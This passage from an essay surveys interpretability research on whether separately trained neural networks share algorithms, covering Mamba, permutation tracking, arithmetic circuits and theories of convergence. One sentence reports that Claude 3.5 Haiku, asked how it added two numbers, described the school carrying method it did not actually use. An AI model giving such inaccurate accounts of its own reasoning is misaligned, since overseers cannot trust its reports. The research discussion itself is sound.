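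All these models share the algorithm if it is "notice the repeated name, avoid it and copy the other one", but GPT-2 small uses a different algorithm if lowering the score of the repeated name is also a step. That step is hard to dismiss as a detail in GPT-2 medium, where the most important head performs it.

A much simpler network suggests that even the shorter description doesn't fit every model able to do the task. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes a transformer with one layer and two attention heads that perfectly solves a version of the task without ordinary language. Given "John Mary Mary", for example, it outputs "John". Because heads in the same layer work in parallel, one head can't detect the repetition and pass that signal to the other to decide where to look. The task is easier than completing English sentences, but it shows that a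 network can pick out the right name without GPT-2's sequence of steps.

### One feature with opposite uses

Merullo and colleagues also gave GPT-2 medium a task about coloured objects. A prompt might mention a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, then ask for the colour of the pencil. Of the 32 most important heads for this task, 25 were also among the most important for finding the indirect object. In both tasks, the model first detects that a word has occurred before. Later heads use this information to avoid the repeated name when finding the indirect object, while in the coloured objects task it helps them find the answer, which is next to the earlier "pencil".

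So one model can use the same feature in opposite ways. Even if two models both have this feature, or have similar representations more generally, that does not show that they use the same algorithm. One also has to know what later steps do with the information.

GPT-2 medium's accuracy on the coloured-objects task was only 49.6 per cent. It always chose one of the three colours, but often the wrong one. The S-inhibition heads were active but spread their signal over all the colours, so they didn't help to rule any out. When the researchers adjusted four heads to make the circuit work more as it does for names, accuracy rose to 93.7 per cent. The later heads also changed as the account of the indirect-object circuit predicted. This is good evidence that the account describes how these heads work, and not just how they respond to sentences about Mary and John.

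Tigges and colleagues warn that harder tasks may have a greater variety of solutions. Their tasks were easy enough for small models, and the Pythia models have similar designs and training data.

### Transformers and Mamba

Changing the architecture can replace the components entirely. Mamba, for example, has no attention heads. It is a *state-space model*, which reads text one token at a time and keeps a fixed-size running summary called its state. Each layer also contains a short *convolution*, which mixes information from each token with that from the few tokens just before it.

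*Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models* (2025) compared several architectures on *associative recall*, in which a network sees pairs of items and must give the partner of one of them. If the text is "Ann 7 Bob 4 Ann", the answer is 7. Transformers and a state-space model called Based fully succeeded, Mamba and DeltaNet came close, and H3 and Hyena failed.

The successful transformers and Based used induction, which stores each item together with its partner. Mamba also used induction, but relied on short convolutions where a transformer uses attention. On a second task, in which the items formed a hierarchy, each architecture used the same mechanism as before. But with its convolutions removed, Mamba could learn a form of induction that was more like attention.

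This is a better case of one algorithm with different realizations than replacing one name mover with another. A convolution always mixes tokens at fixed distances, while an attention head weights tokens by their content, so explaining how one works would not explain the other. Mamba's behaviour without convolutions suggests that the parts available to a network can affect which realization it learns.

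*On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (2026) describes a minimal circuit with which Mamba could do this. For "Ann 7 Bob 4 Ann", it works roughly as follows:

1. The convolution combines neighbouring tokens, so that at "7" the network holds the pair "Ann, 7".
2. The network adds this pair to its state, with "Ann" as the key for finding it again. It does the same with "Bob, 4".
3. At the second "Ann", the network uses "Ann" to retrieve the stored pair.
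4. The output keeps only the second half of the pair, which is 7.

*Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) had already reported evidence of a similar circuit in a Mamba model trained on ordinary text. It compared a 130-million-parameter Mamba model with a Pythia model of similar size. When the researchers patched Mamba's internal states on a copying task, the state in layer 17 of 24 mattered most, and the convolution in that layer had put the pair into it. This could be consistent with the 2025 study's conclusion that Mamba performs induction through convolutions and not through its state, if the convolution forms the pairs and the state only carries them forward. A convolution that covers four tokens couldn't retrieve something from much earlier in the text by itself.

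Wang, Ge and colleagues conclude that Mamba and transformers use the same induction algorithm. This seems reasonable if the algorithm is to pair each item with its successor, look up the pair by its first item and output the second. That description is more than a restatement of the task, because a network could instead find the position of the earlier "Ann" and read whatever is at the next position, without ever storing "Ann" and "7" as a pair.

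The two architectures store the pair in different places, however. In a transformer, the token B in a sequence "A B" carries the information that A came before it. Mamba stores the pair one token later, at whatever comes after B. Wang, Ge and colleagues found the same delay in an early look at how Mamba identifies indirect objects, and they don't know what it is for. A more important difference is that a transformer's attention can go back to every earlier token separately, while Mamba must fit everything into a state of fixed size. As a text gets longer, pairs in that state can interfere with one another. Storing pairs and looking them up explains why both models succeed, but explaining when Mamba fails would also require describing its state.

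### How similar their features are

Wang, Ge and colleagues also compared features, using sparse autoencoders trained on every layer of Pythia and Mamba. For each Pythia feature, they looked for the Mamba feature whose activations correlated best with it over a million tokens. For comparison, they did the same with a Pythia model trained from another seed, and with a second set of autoencoders trained on the original Pythia model.

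| Pythia's features compared with | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| A second set of autoencoders on the same model | 0.81 |
| Pythia trained from another seed | 0.76 |
| Mamba | 0.74 |

Most of the shortfall from a correlation of 1 was present even when the model stayed the same. Changing the model's seed lowered the average correlation by another 0.05, and changing the architecture lowered it by only 0.02 more. The last figure may slightly understate the effect of changing the architecture, because Mamba has twice as many layers and so had twice as many features to choose from. Individual neurons in the two models showed almost no similarity.

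These correlations look higher than Paulo and Belrose's results would suggest, but the two studies measured different things. Features can fire on much the same tokens even if their directions differ. Wang, Ge and colleagues also used the older type of autoencoder, which Paulo and Belrose found to be more stable.

The best-matched features were mostly simple ones that respond to a single word, a punctuation mark or a digit. Pairs of features for more complex patterns usually had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8, even when both seemed to be about the same thing. The two models were trained on the same text, tokenized the same way, so it isn't surprising that both had features for common tokens. The results are good evidence of representational universality across architectures, especially for simple features, but the evidence for a shared algorithm comes from the patching experiments.

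### Two code models and two languages

Most of these studies vary one factor at a time, but *What, Where, and How* (Wilam, 2026) varies both the model and the programming language. It tests Qwen2.5-Coder and DeepSeek-Coder, two code-writing models with about 7 billion parameters each, on Python and Rust. This makes it possible to distinguish patterns specific to a language from those specific to a model.

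For each of 58 concepts in Python and 57 in Rust, Wilam wrote prompts that used the concept in many different ways. For a "for" loop, one prompt might loop over a list and another over a range of numbers. He kept the neurons that were active in all of a concept's prompts, then removed any that were also active when the concept's keyword appeared outside its normal role, such as in a comment or a variable name. The share of neurons that remained measures how much of the model's response is to the concept and not just to the word.

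The two models roughly agreed on which concepts had the largest shares. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.64 for Python and 0.67 for Rust. But the signal for the concepts was clearest around layers 6 and 7 in DeepSeek for both languages, and around layers 17 to 19 in Qwen. The number of active neurons also grew differently across layers in the two models. For simple Python keywords such as "import" and "break", Qwen had an early burst of activity that DeepSeek lacked.

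Wilam concludes that universality holds for what models represent but not for how they organize the computation. The claim about representation is plausible, but the keywords themselves may explain part of the agreement between the models. In both models' rankings, the Python keywords "for" and "if" had smaller shares than their Rust counterparts, and Wilam attributes such differences to how ambiguous a keyword is. Two models could agree about which keywords are ambiguous without representing the concepts in the same way. The result therefore supports a limited kind of representational universality.

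The second half is harder to assess because Wilam's circuits are sets of neurons without the connections between them, so they don't show what steps the models carry out. Two models could perform the same steps at different depths, just as Mamba's features tend to match Pythia features at about the same relative depth even though Mamba has twice as many layers. The difference in depth would matter to the algorithm if it changed the order of the steps. For instance, DeepSeek might use its representation of a loop to work out what a variable refers to, while Qwen works that out first. Testing this would require changing the representation of the loop in each model and seeing which later computations change.

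## Networks that do the same task by different algorithms

The comparison of the two code models did not establish whether their steps differ. In a few other cases, researchers have found an intermediate variable that some networks use and others lack, even though they all do the same task. These cases are the main evidence against the claim that successful networks share an algorithm.

### Keeping track of rearrangements

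In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) gave language models a longer version of the permutation task. The model reads up to 100 permutations and must give the current order of the objects after each one. The sequences rearranged either three objects, which have six possible orders, or five. The task stands in for others in which a model must follow a changing situation, such as a game or a running program. In most experiments, the researchers further trained a Pythia model with 160 million parameters on 900,000 sequences.

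Almost all of the models learned one of two methods. None of them seemed to apply the permutations one at a time, as a person probably would. A transformer with 12 layers can't take 100 steps in a row.

The *associative algorithm* combines neighbouring permutations into groups that double in size. With eight permutations, the first layer combines them into pairs, the second combines the pairs into fours, and the third combines the fours into the whole sequence. This works because grouping doesn't affect the result as long as the permutations stay in order. Seven layers are enough for 100 permutations.

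The *parity-associative algorithm* first works out whether the overall permutation is even or odd. It only has to count the odd permutations in the sequence, which a few early layers can do for all positions at once. If 41 are odd, for example, the overall permutation is odd, which rules out half of the possible orders. The network then finds the right order among the rest by combining groups, much as in the associative algorithm.

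Li and colleagues distinguished the two methods partly by patching. They changed the first permutation in a sequence, ran the network, and restored some of its internal states from the original sequence. In networks of the parity type, restoring states in the middle layers produced answers with the wrong parity. These networks had combined the parity of the changed sequence with other information about the original one, so they represented parity as a separate variable. Their early layers also had attention heads that attended mainly to odd permutations, which the associative networks lacked.

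The two types also learn and fail differently:

| | Associative | Parity-associative |
|---|---|---|
| When a linear probe can read the parity | In the last layer, if at all | From early layers on |
| What the network learns first | Parity and order together | Parity |
| What fails first on long sequences | Parity and order together | Order, while parity is still right |
| Success on sequences longer than those in training | Usually better | Usually worse |

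Changing the order of the training examples could change which algorithm a network learned, but model size made little difference. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the associative and parity-associative algorithms, whether or not they were pretrained on text. Pythia models tended to learn the associative algorithm if they were pretrained and the parity-associative algorithm if they started from random weights.

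The researchers could also steer which algorithm a model learned. Models that first learned to predict parity went on to learn the parity-associative algorithm. When models started from random weights and first learned to predict sequences in which certain permutations tended to occur together, they always learned the associative algorithm. Training on random sequences had no such effect.

This is good evidence that the networks' algorithms differ, although Li and colleagues point out that a network could pass their tests without following either algorithm exactly. They also leave open how parity-associative networks combine the information that remains once parity is known. The networks' method for doing this seems fragile and may vary between runs, so "parity-associative" could cover more than one algorithm.

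### Three ways to compute a norm

Even a very simple task can have several solutions. The *L1 norm* of a list of numbers is their sum after dropping any minus signs, so the norm of 3, −2 and 4 is 9. Liao, Liu and Tegmark (2023), in *Generating Interpretable Networks Using Hypernetworks*, studied networks that compute this for lists of 16 numbers, and found three algorithms:

- The double-sided algorithm adds up the positive numbers, adds up the negative ones without their signs, and combines the totals. Here this gives 7 + 2 = 9.
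- The "pudding" algorithm doubles the total of the positive numbers and subtracts the sum of the whole list. Here this gives 14 − 5 = 9. In principle it needs only 17 neurons for 16 numbers, while the double-sided algorithm needs 32.
- The convexity algorithm adds up many neurons with random weights and rescales the result, which gives only an approximation.

The convexity algorithm makes errors of its own. If its weights follow a bell curve and there are enough neurons, the output depends only on the sum of the squares of the numbers. The lists (3, 4) and (5, 0) would then get the same answer, because the squares in each add up to 25, even though their L1 norms are 7 and 5.

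Liao and colleagues generated these networks with a *hypernetwork*, a network trained to produce the weights of another network, instead of training them directly. They included a setting that trades accuracy for simplicity. The convexity algorithm appeared first in all 33 seeds. Some networks kept it, especially when the setting favoured simplicity, while others switched to one of the exact methods. The pudding algorithm was the most common, although the researchers had expected only the double-sided one.

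They also trained one network in the ordinary way. It was more accurate than the generated networks but much harder to interpret, and their best guess is that it used a messier version of the pudding algorithm. The study shows that one training process can find several algorithms for the same function, but it doesn't show how often ordinary training does so.

### Circles or heuristics

Researchers have given several accounts of how language models do arithmetic, but it is less clear that these accounts describe different algorithms. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied how GPT-J-6B, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B add two numbers from 0 to 99. The models got 80.5, 77.2 and 98.0 per cent of the sums right, respectively.

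All three models place each number along a line and on several circles, a shape that Kantamneni and Tegmark call a helix. The circles have periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, so 7, 17 and 27 share a position on the circle of period 10. In GPT-J, attention heads bring the helices for both numbers to the last position in the text. Neurons in layers 14 to 18 use them to build a helix for the sum, and later layers turn that helix into an answer.

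Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the Clock algorithm, but they could not find the step that would multiply the sines and cosines. Their evidence therefore supports a more general description that also covers the Pizza algorithm.

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) had reached a very different conclusion about GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models. They looked at the 200 most important neurons in each of 16 layers of Llama 3 8B, separately for addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Most of these neurons followed narrow rules. For 226 − 68, one neuron fires because the answer is between 150 and 180, and another might fire because 226 is even. Each neuron contributes a little, and together they usually make the right answer the most likely one.

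About 91 per cent of the neurons fitted at least one type of rule. When the researchers disabled all the neurons that fitted one type, accuracy on problems where that rule applied fell by an average of 29 points from about 95 per cent. They concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a single algorithm.

Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to add two numbers by combining a rough calculation with an exact one. For 36 + 59, one pathway estimates that the sum is near 92. Another uses the fact that adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they give 95. When asked how it got this answer, the model describes the usual school method of carrying the 1, which is not what it did.

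*Addition in Four Movements* (2025) sorts studies of arithmetic into an algorithmic camp and a heuristic camp. Differences between models can't be the main reason the camps disagree, because a team from each studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. The two teams may have described the same mechanism in different ways. For example, a neuron that fires when the sum is even follows a heuristic, but it also picks out one side of the circle of period 2. Haiku's two pathways could also fit both descriptions, with the last digit on a circle of period 10 and the estimate on a line or a much larger circle.

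In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found something similar in Llama 3.1 8B. Twenty-eight neurons, 0.2 per cent of those in layer 18, account for most of that layer's contribution to addition. Disabling them cut accuracy from 95 to 24 per cent, while disabling all the layer's other neurons cut it only to 86 per cent. The 28 neurons form groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and each group contributes to the circle with its own period. For 18 + 4, the outputs of the period-5 group add up to an arrow pointing at 2, the remainder when 22 is divided by 5. Each group therefore computes a sum on a circle, although the individual neurons in it follow fairly narrow rules.

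So the trigonometric and heuristic accounts probably describe much the same mechanism for addition in this model, but they don't match completely. Feucht and colleagues had to make the circles ten times larger than normal to change the model's answers by moving its position on them. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a summary from the company that employs many of the researchers, acknowledges that this leaves the account incomplete. The heuristics also cover multiplication and division, where Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the helix captured less of what the model used.

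The two models may still differ in realization. A neuron in Llama multiplies two quantities that it reads from the residual stream, so one quantity can carry information about the first number and the other about the second. GPT-J has ordinary neurons, which can't multiply directly. If both models add on circles, they may be a good example of one algorithm with different realizations.

### Real differences in arithmetic

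Feucht and colleagues also found a clearer difference between algorithms. When Llama is asked which month is six months after August, it adds 8 and 6 with the same neurons that it uses for ordinary sums, gets 14, and then converts 14 to February. Small networks use circles for modular addition, but Llama doesn't do this addition on a circle, even though it represents the 12 months in one.

They tested this by transplanting the internal state from questions about months into unrelated addition problems. The model then gave the expected sum, such as 14, or that sum plus 100, in over 60 per cent of cases. It often did so even when the transplanted state came from month questions it had got wrong, so it could add correctly and then fail to convert the sum into a month.

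The numbers 2 and 14 have the same position on a circle of 12, so a network that adds on that circle has no variable that distinguishes them. Llama has such a variable, and changing it changes the answer. The two methods therefore differ in their steps, not just in their components.

The unused circle of months is also a reason not to infer an algorithm from a representation. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a study of 16 language models and 800 reasoning problems. The models' representations were most alike on problems where their reasoning failed, and became much less alike once the models began writing their answers.

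Training data and the format of numbers can also affect the algorithm. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) describes a small transformer, trained to multiply four-digit numbers, that developed an explicit variable for the carry. Each digit of the answer had a space before it, and the network stored the carry there. The paper suggests that large language models often lack such a variable because their training data never required them to learn one. However, *Addition in Four Movements* cites studies that found parts dedicated to carrying in some models with about 7 billion parameters.

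The models in the dispute over heuristics read a number such as 226 as a single token. Google's Gemma 2 9B reads each digit separately, so Kantamneni and Tegmark expect it to need extra steps to combine them. These are probably real differences between models rather than different descriptions of one mechanism.

### A hundred copies of BERT

Researchers knew that networks with similar test scores could differ greatly well before they could trace many circuits. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of BERT, an early language model from Google, to judge whether one sentence implies another. All the copies started with the same pretrained weights and saw the same examples. They differed only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of a small classifier on top of BERT.

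Every copy scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent on the standard test, and any two gave the same answer to 93.1 per cent of the questions on average. The researchers then tested the copies on sentences that require syntax, such as "The doctor visited the lawyer", which does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". A model that assumes a sentence implies anything made up of the same words will get this wrong. Accuracy on examples of this type ranged from 0 to 66.2 per cent, and guessing would give 50 per cent.

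McCoy and colleagues inferred the difference from the models' answers, which is weaker evidence about algorithms than an intervention would be. A later study by Juneja and colleagues (2022), cited in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), found a difference in the weights too. The copies that did better on syntax and those that relied on shared words were in separate *basins*. Within a basin, one can gradually change one network's weights into another's while keeping the loss low. This didn't work between the basins, which suggests that the two groups had learned different solutions.

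### Why these cases weaken the argument

According to the argument about explanation, what many networks share explains their common success. Sometimes they share only a function from inputs to outputs. Llama and a small network trained to add modulo 12 can both find the month six months after August, but only Llama computes 14 as an intermediate step. Saying that both succeed because they compute the right month only restates that they succeed. Each network's algorithm still explains its own success, but that explanation doesn't come from what the networks share.

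One network may also run several algorithms at once. Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that the Clock could be one of several methods a language model uses for addition. Two networks might then contain the same methods but rely on them to different degrees, so simply calling their algorithms the same or different would be misleading. Unlike the many descriptions that fitted the tiny XOR networks, these methods would be separate processes that researchers could in principle disable separately. But separate pathways don't always mean separate algorithms. Haiku's estimate and its last digit are both necessary to get 95, so calling them two steps of one algorithm seems more natural.

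In other cases, networks may have no compact algorithm to share. If the heuristics in Llama had no further organization, describing them would take thousands of rules, one or more for nearly every important neuron, and would hardly be simpler than describing the circuit. Another network might use quite different rules, and saying that both use many heuristics would not explain which problems either gets right. The groups of neurons that Feucht and colleagues found make this less of a worry for addition, but not every task has such a regular structure.

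Finally, networks may agree only on inputs like those in their training data. A defender of the argument could say that the BERT copies that scored poorly on syntax never learned to judge implication, so they aren't an example of two algorithms for the same task. That seems fair, but then the standard test couldn't show which copies had learned the task.

The same problem arises for permutations. Li and colleagues trained five GPT-2 models on gradually longer sequences. After training on sequences of 25 permutations, all five were perfect at that length, but only the two associative models could handle 50 without further training. Someone who had tested the five models only at 25 could easily have concluded that they had all learned the same thing.

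### Looking for a more abstract algorithm

One reply is that networks with different algorithms may still share a more abstract one. Both types of permutation network, for example, combine neighbouring groups that double in size. This description is specific enough to exclude a network that applies permutations one at a time, and it explains why the length of sequence that the networks can handle grows so quickly with each layer. But it leaves out parity, so it can't explain why one type of network gives wrong orders with the right parity.

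The reply works better for some of the L1 networks. The norm, plotted against any one number in the list, is a V with its corner at zero. The double-sided and pudding algorithms both make a corner like this for each number, in slightly different ways, and add up the results. The network trained in the ordinary way probably does too. The convexity algorithm doesn't make a separate corner for each number, so the abstract description covers only the exact methods. The description also helps to explain why those methods are exact.

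A useful description that covers all the BERT copies is much harder to find. One that includes both syntax and a preference for shared words would have to be something like "compare the sentences and choose a label", which would fit almost any network trained on the task. These cases don't settle whether there is a principled point at which to stop making descriptions more abstract, but they show that whenever a description drops a variable to cover more networks, it can no longer explain whatever depended on that variable.

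### Limiting the claim to a class of networks

One could instead claim only that networks of a certain kind share an algorithm, just as Kim proposed separate reductions for humans and reptiles. The permutation networks provide some support for this claim, which holds fairly well for pretrained Pythia models because they mostly learned the associative algorithm.

But GPT-2 models split about evenly, and their architecture, size and previous training did not determine which algorithm they learned. The BERT copies even started with identical pretrained weights. Finding that the members of a class share an algorithm is informative if the class is defined by training history. For example, the networks that first learned to predict parity could have used either algorithm, but they used the same one. If a class were instead defined as all the networks that learned the associative algorithm, its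 members would share an algorithm by definition.

Limiting the claim also creates a difficulty for the argument. Networks with the same architecture, starting weights and training history are more likely to have similar circuits. If they do, their shared algorithm is no longer a reason to explain them at the level of algorithms rather than circuits. The argument needs a class of networks similar enough to use the same algorithm but different enough to have different circuits. Such classes may exist, but researchers have to show this for each one.

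### Explaining a population by its mix of algorithms

A third reply drops the claim that all the networks share an algorithm and instead explains the population by the proportion that use each one. If about half of GPT-2 runs learn each permutation algorithm, we can expect a roughly even split in a new set of runs. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) mentions other work in which networks trained from different seeds fell into two clusters, in both mechanism and behaviour, so such mixtures may be fairly common.

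But a mixture doesn't explain how any particular network succeeds. Suppose a sequence of permutations of three objects is so long that the associative networks can only guess, while the parity networks still get the parity right but guess the rest. The associative networks will be right one time in six and the parity networks one time in three. A population with equal numbers of both will be right one time in four, which isn't the accuracy of any network in it. Sober's example of the two carcinogens has the same structure.

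But the mixture still supports explaining networks by their algorithms, because the algorithms make a difference to behaviour even when networks don't share one. If we know a permutation network's algorithm, we can tell whether to expect its first errors on long sequences to have the right parity, without knowing its weights. We can't tell this just from knowing that the network gives correct answers on shorter sequences.

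## Why separately trained networks converge

Separately trained networks sometimes learn different algorithms, but they learn the same one often enough to need an explanation. Multiple realizability allows unlike things to play the same role, but doesn't explain why they do so reliably. Fodor put the general question as "why is there anything except physics?" Economies that use gold, paper or electronic records as money all consist of particles that follow the laws of physics, so why should they all follow Gresham's law as well?

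Loewer discusses an example from the philosopher Philip Kitcher. In the early eighteenth century, John Arbuthnot found that more boys than girls had been born in London in each of 82 years. One could in principle trace the physics of every conception and add up the results, but the regularity would still look like a huge coincidence. R. A. Fisher later explained it by natural selection, and it no longer looks like one. Similarly, separate histories of a hundred training runs would not explain why the networks ended up alike.

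### Fluids near a critical point

In "Multiple Realizability and Universality" (2000), the philosopher Robert Batterman argued that physicists had already explained a case of this kind. *Universality and RG Explanations* (Batterman 2017) describes it in detail. Liquid water and vapour can exist side by side in a closed kettle, but only below a certain temperature and pressure, called the critical point. As the kettle approaches this point, the densities of the liquid and the vapour get closer until they are equal. Water's critical temperature is about 374°C and carbon dioxide's is 31°C, but the difference in density vanishes in the same way in both. In 1945 E. A. Guggenheim plotted eight fluids on rescaled axes, and their curves coincided. The magnetization of a heated magnet also vanishes in much the same way.

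Physicists explain this with the *renormalization group*, a method for working out how a description changes as one zooms out. In a simple model, a magnet is a grid of arrows that point up or down. Physicists divide the grid into blocks of nine, replace each block with one arrow that points the way most of the nine do, shrink the new grid to the old spacing, and repeat. Near the critical point, patches of up arrows sit inside patches of down arrows, which sit inside larger patches of up arrows, so the new grid looks much like the old one. But each round discards some detail about the forces between neighbours, so magnets and fluids that start with very different forces end up with the same description. The only features that still matter are the number of dimensions and the symmetry of the quantity that vanishes at the critical point, which for a magnet depends on the directions its arrows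 can take.

By the same reasoning, the similarity should have limits. For example, a magnetic film is effectively two-dimensional, so its magnetization vanishes differently from that of a solid block.

Some critics, including Alexander Reutlinger and Marc Lange, think that what the systems have in common is enough to explain their similarity. Batterman replies that an explanation must also show why those features matter and the others don't. Alexander Franklin agrees that the renormalization group best explains the similarity, but argues that this explanation is reducible, so the case is no obstacle to reduction.

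James Woodward (2023), in *Batter (man)ing Fundamentalism*, points out that this kind of universality requires much more than multiple realizability. Suppose the generalizations of everyday psychology held for humans only when their brains were wired in one exact way, and for Martians only when their silicon brains were in some equally special state. Psychology would be multiply realized, but its generalizations would fail after almost any change to either kind of brain. Likewise, finding two networks that both add angles is much less interesting if networks trained from most other seeds do something else.

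*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) compares the representations shared across models to critical phenomena in physics. This is only an analogy so far, and nobody has a renormalization group for neural networks that shows which details of training don't affect the result. The paper argues that a theory of learning is emerging, but it describes current understanding as primitive and training methods as largely the product of trial and error.

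### What most starting points lead to

Loewer thinks the answer to Fodor's question must lie within physics, but not in its dynamical laws alone, because these would allow an ice cube in warm water to grow. In *The emergence of time's arrows and special science laws from physics* (2011), he adds that the universe began in a state of very low entropy, and that there is a uniform probability distribution over the exact arrangements of particles it could have had then. Given these additions, the ice cube will almost certainly melt. Loewer conjectures that Gresham's law is also highly probable given the existence of societies, money and so on, but he doesn't derive it.

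Training has similar ingredients: a rule for changing the weights, a set of examples, and a distribution from which each seed draws the starting weights. One could explain convergence by showing that nearly all starting weights lead to the same algorithm. The theorem of He and colleagues about group composition comes close to this, showing that each neuron almost surely ends up with a single representation. Researchers have an advantage over economists because they know the training rule exactly and can record every weight. Simon and colleagues say that none of the process is hidden, but its complexity makes it hard to understand.

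### The largest margin

A network's *margin* on a sum is the gap between the score of the right answer and the score of the highest-scoring wrong answer. Larger weights can widen this gap without changing the method, so networks should be compared with the total size of their weights held fixed. Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, worked out which networks have the largest margin on the sum where their margin is smallest. Training often includes a small penalty on large weights. As this penalty shrinks towards zero, the networks that do best in training approach the largest possible margin.

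For addition modulo a prime, Morwani and colleagues proved that each neuron in such a network uses a single frequency, and that the network as a whole uses every frequency. Modulo 113, this means all 56. The proof goes roughly as follows:

1. Imagine a contest in which one player chooses a network and an opponent chooses which sums to test it on. If neither can do better by changing their choice, the network has the largest possible margin.
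2. The task treats all sums alike, so guess that the opponent tests them all equally often.
3. Compare the right answer with the average wrong answer instead of the best one. The average gap is then a total over neurons, and one can ask which kind of neuron adds the most for its size.
4. Each neuron has weights for *a*, for *b* and for the answer. For each frequency, multiply its strengths in these three sets of weights, then add up the products. A neuron with strength 1 at one frequency in all three sets contributes 1. If it splits its weights equally between two frequencies, each strength falls to about 0.71 and the total contribution to about 0.71, so it is best to use only one.
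5. Combine such neurons so that all wrong answers tie, which makes the average wrong answer as good as the best. This takes every frequency. With all 56 cosines, the right answer scores 56 and every wrong answer scores −0.5. Without one of them, some wrong answers would score more than others.

The theorem assumes one hidden layer, neurons that square their inputs, at least 448 neurons for sums modulo 113, an unusual measure of weight size, and training on every possible sum. It describes the best possible network but does not prove that training finds it. In experiments, networks that met the assumptions came close to the maximum. Networks with ordinary neurons and the usual penalty came fairly close to the predicted pattern: a typical neuron had about 90 per cent of the power in its input weights at one frequency.

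Margin maximization explains well why neurons specialize in single frequencies, but it explains less well which frequencies a network uses. It predicts that a network uses all of them. McCracken and colleagues found this in the simplest multilayer perceptrons, but transformers use only a handful. For S5, a similar theorem predicts that networks use every representation except the trivial one, but most of the networks that Chughtai and colleagues trained used only two.

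If networks did reach the maximum, this would also weaken the case for explaining them at the level of algorithms, because every seed would produce the same set of frequencies and the circuits would differ much less. That case needs an explanation of why algorithms converge that still allows circuits to vary.

### Harder tasks and fewer solutions

Cao and Yamins argued in 2024 that networks converge because hard tasks have few solutions. Among networks of a fixed size, many different arrangements of weights may solve an easy task, but only a few can solve a hard one. Two networks that solve the hard task are therefore likely to be similar. Cao and Yamins called this the contravariance principle and stated it informally. *Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) turned it into theorems.

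Yamins and Nayebi measure a task's difficulty by the smallest number of nonlinear neurons a network needs in a layer to perform it. Suppose a linear map converts one network's activations into the other's, both before and after the layer's nonlinear step. A neuron that replaces negative values with zero puts a kink in the network's response where its input crosses zero. A reversible linear map can stretch or rotate the response but can't remove the kink, so the kinks in the two networks have to coincide, which means that individual neurons match. If a layer has 100 neurons and the task needs at least 80 of them to be nonlinear, at least 80 have exact counterparts in the other network. Yamins and Nayebi also prove that, for a hard enough task and networks with few neurons to spare, a linear match at the last layer implies one at every earlier layer.

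Some of the evidence fits this explanation. The tiny XOR networks had more possible interpretations when their layers were wider, and fewer when they learned several logic gates at once. But predicting text is surely hard, and few neurons in GPT-2 models had close counterparts in models trained from other seeds. A defender could reply that these models have more neurons than they need, or that no linear map converts one model into another closely enough. It is hard to tell whether this reply is right without a way to measure how difficult predicting text is.

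Tigges and colleagues expected the opposite, that harder tasks might have more varied solutions. The two views are compatible if people use larger networks for harder tasks, since the added size may allow more solutions than the added difficulty rules out. Like margin maximization, though, the contravariance theorems would imply that circuits converge as well as algorithms.

### Shared data

Networks might also converge because their training data have the same structure. Huh and colleagues proposed the best-known version of this idea, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, in 2024. According to the hypothesis, as networks improve, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of the world behind the data, even if some networks learn from images and others from text. The hypothesis fits poorly with the results of *Convergence Without Understanding*, in which language models'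 representations were most alike where their reasoning failed.

Guth and Ménard (2024), in *On the universality of neural encodings in CNNs*, separated the influence of the data from that of the task. They trained image classifiers on three collections of pictures and extracted the main spatial patterns in the small filters that each layer uses to combine neighbouring positions. From the second layer on, the patterns were much the same for every collection and for filters of different sizes. They appeared again, slightly distorted, when the pictures had random labels, so they seem to depend more on the pictures than on the labels the network learns to give them. The weights that combine different features were also similar across collections, but less so.

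However, Guth and Ménard cite earlier work in which networks performed about as well when their spatial filters stayed at their random starting values. This suggests that networks can share these patterns without needing them to perform well, and that what successful networks have in common doesn't always explain their success.

### Simple solutions first

*Simplicity bias* is the tendency of training to find simple functions before complicated ones. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) describes a related process in which two-layer networks learning modular addition pick up frequencies one at a time. According to the paper, there had been plenty of evidence that these frequencies appear, but no precise explanation of why.

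Learning in steps could explain why two networks add angles at different frequencies. When the modulus is prime, relabelling the numbers can turn any frequency into any other, so the task doesn't favour one. The random starting weights must therefore determine which frequency the network learns first, and once a few are enough for the task, there is little pressure to learn more. Of the four explanations, this one fits weak universality best, because the task determines the kind of solution but leaves the details to chance.

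It is hard to say what counts as simple without looking at what networks learn. In the networks that computed the L1 norm, an approximate method always came first. Liao and colleagues hadn't expected it, although it is easy to call that method simple afterwards.

### Whether the known failures fit

The four explanations differ on when networks should fail to converge:

| Explanation | When convergence should fail |
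|---|---|
| Largest margin | Training stops early, or different solutions have nearly equal margins |
| Task difficulty | The network has far more neurons than the task needs |
| Shared data | The data differ, or fit several solutions equally well |
| Simplicity bias | Different solutions are about equally simple |

The GPT-2 models that split between two algorithms for tracking permutations could fit any of these explanations. They may have had capacity to spare, the two algorithms may be about equally simple for a transformer, and nobody has calculated their margins. Shared data alone can't make networks converge, since changing only the order of the examples could change which algorithm a network learned.

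The training examples for the hundred copies of BERT rarely penalized a model for relying on shared words, so solutions based on syntax and solutions based on shared words both fit the data well. The copies ended up in separate basins, which suggests that training brought each one to a good solution nearby rather than the best one overall.

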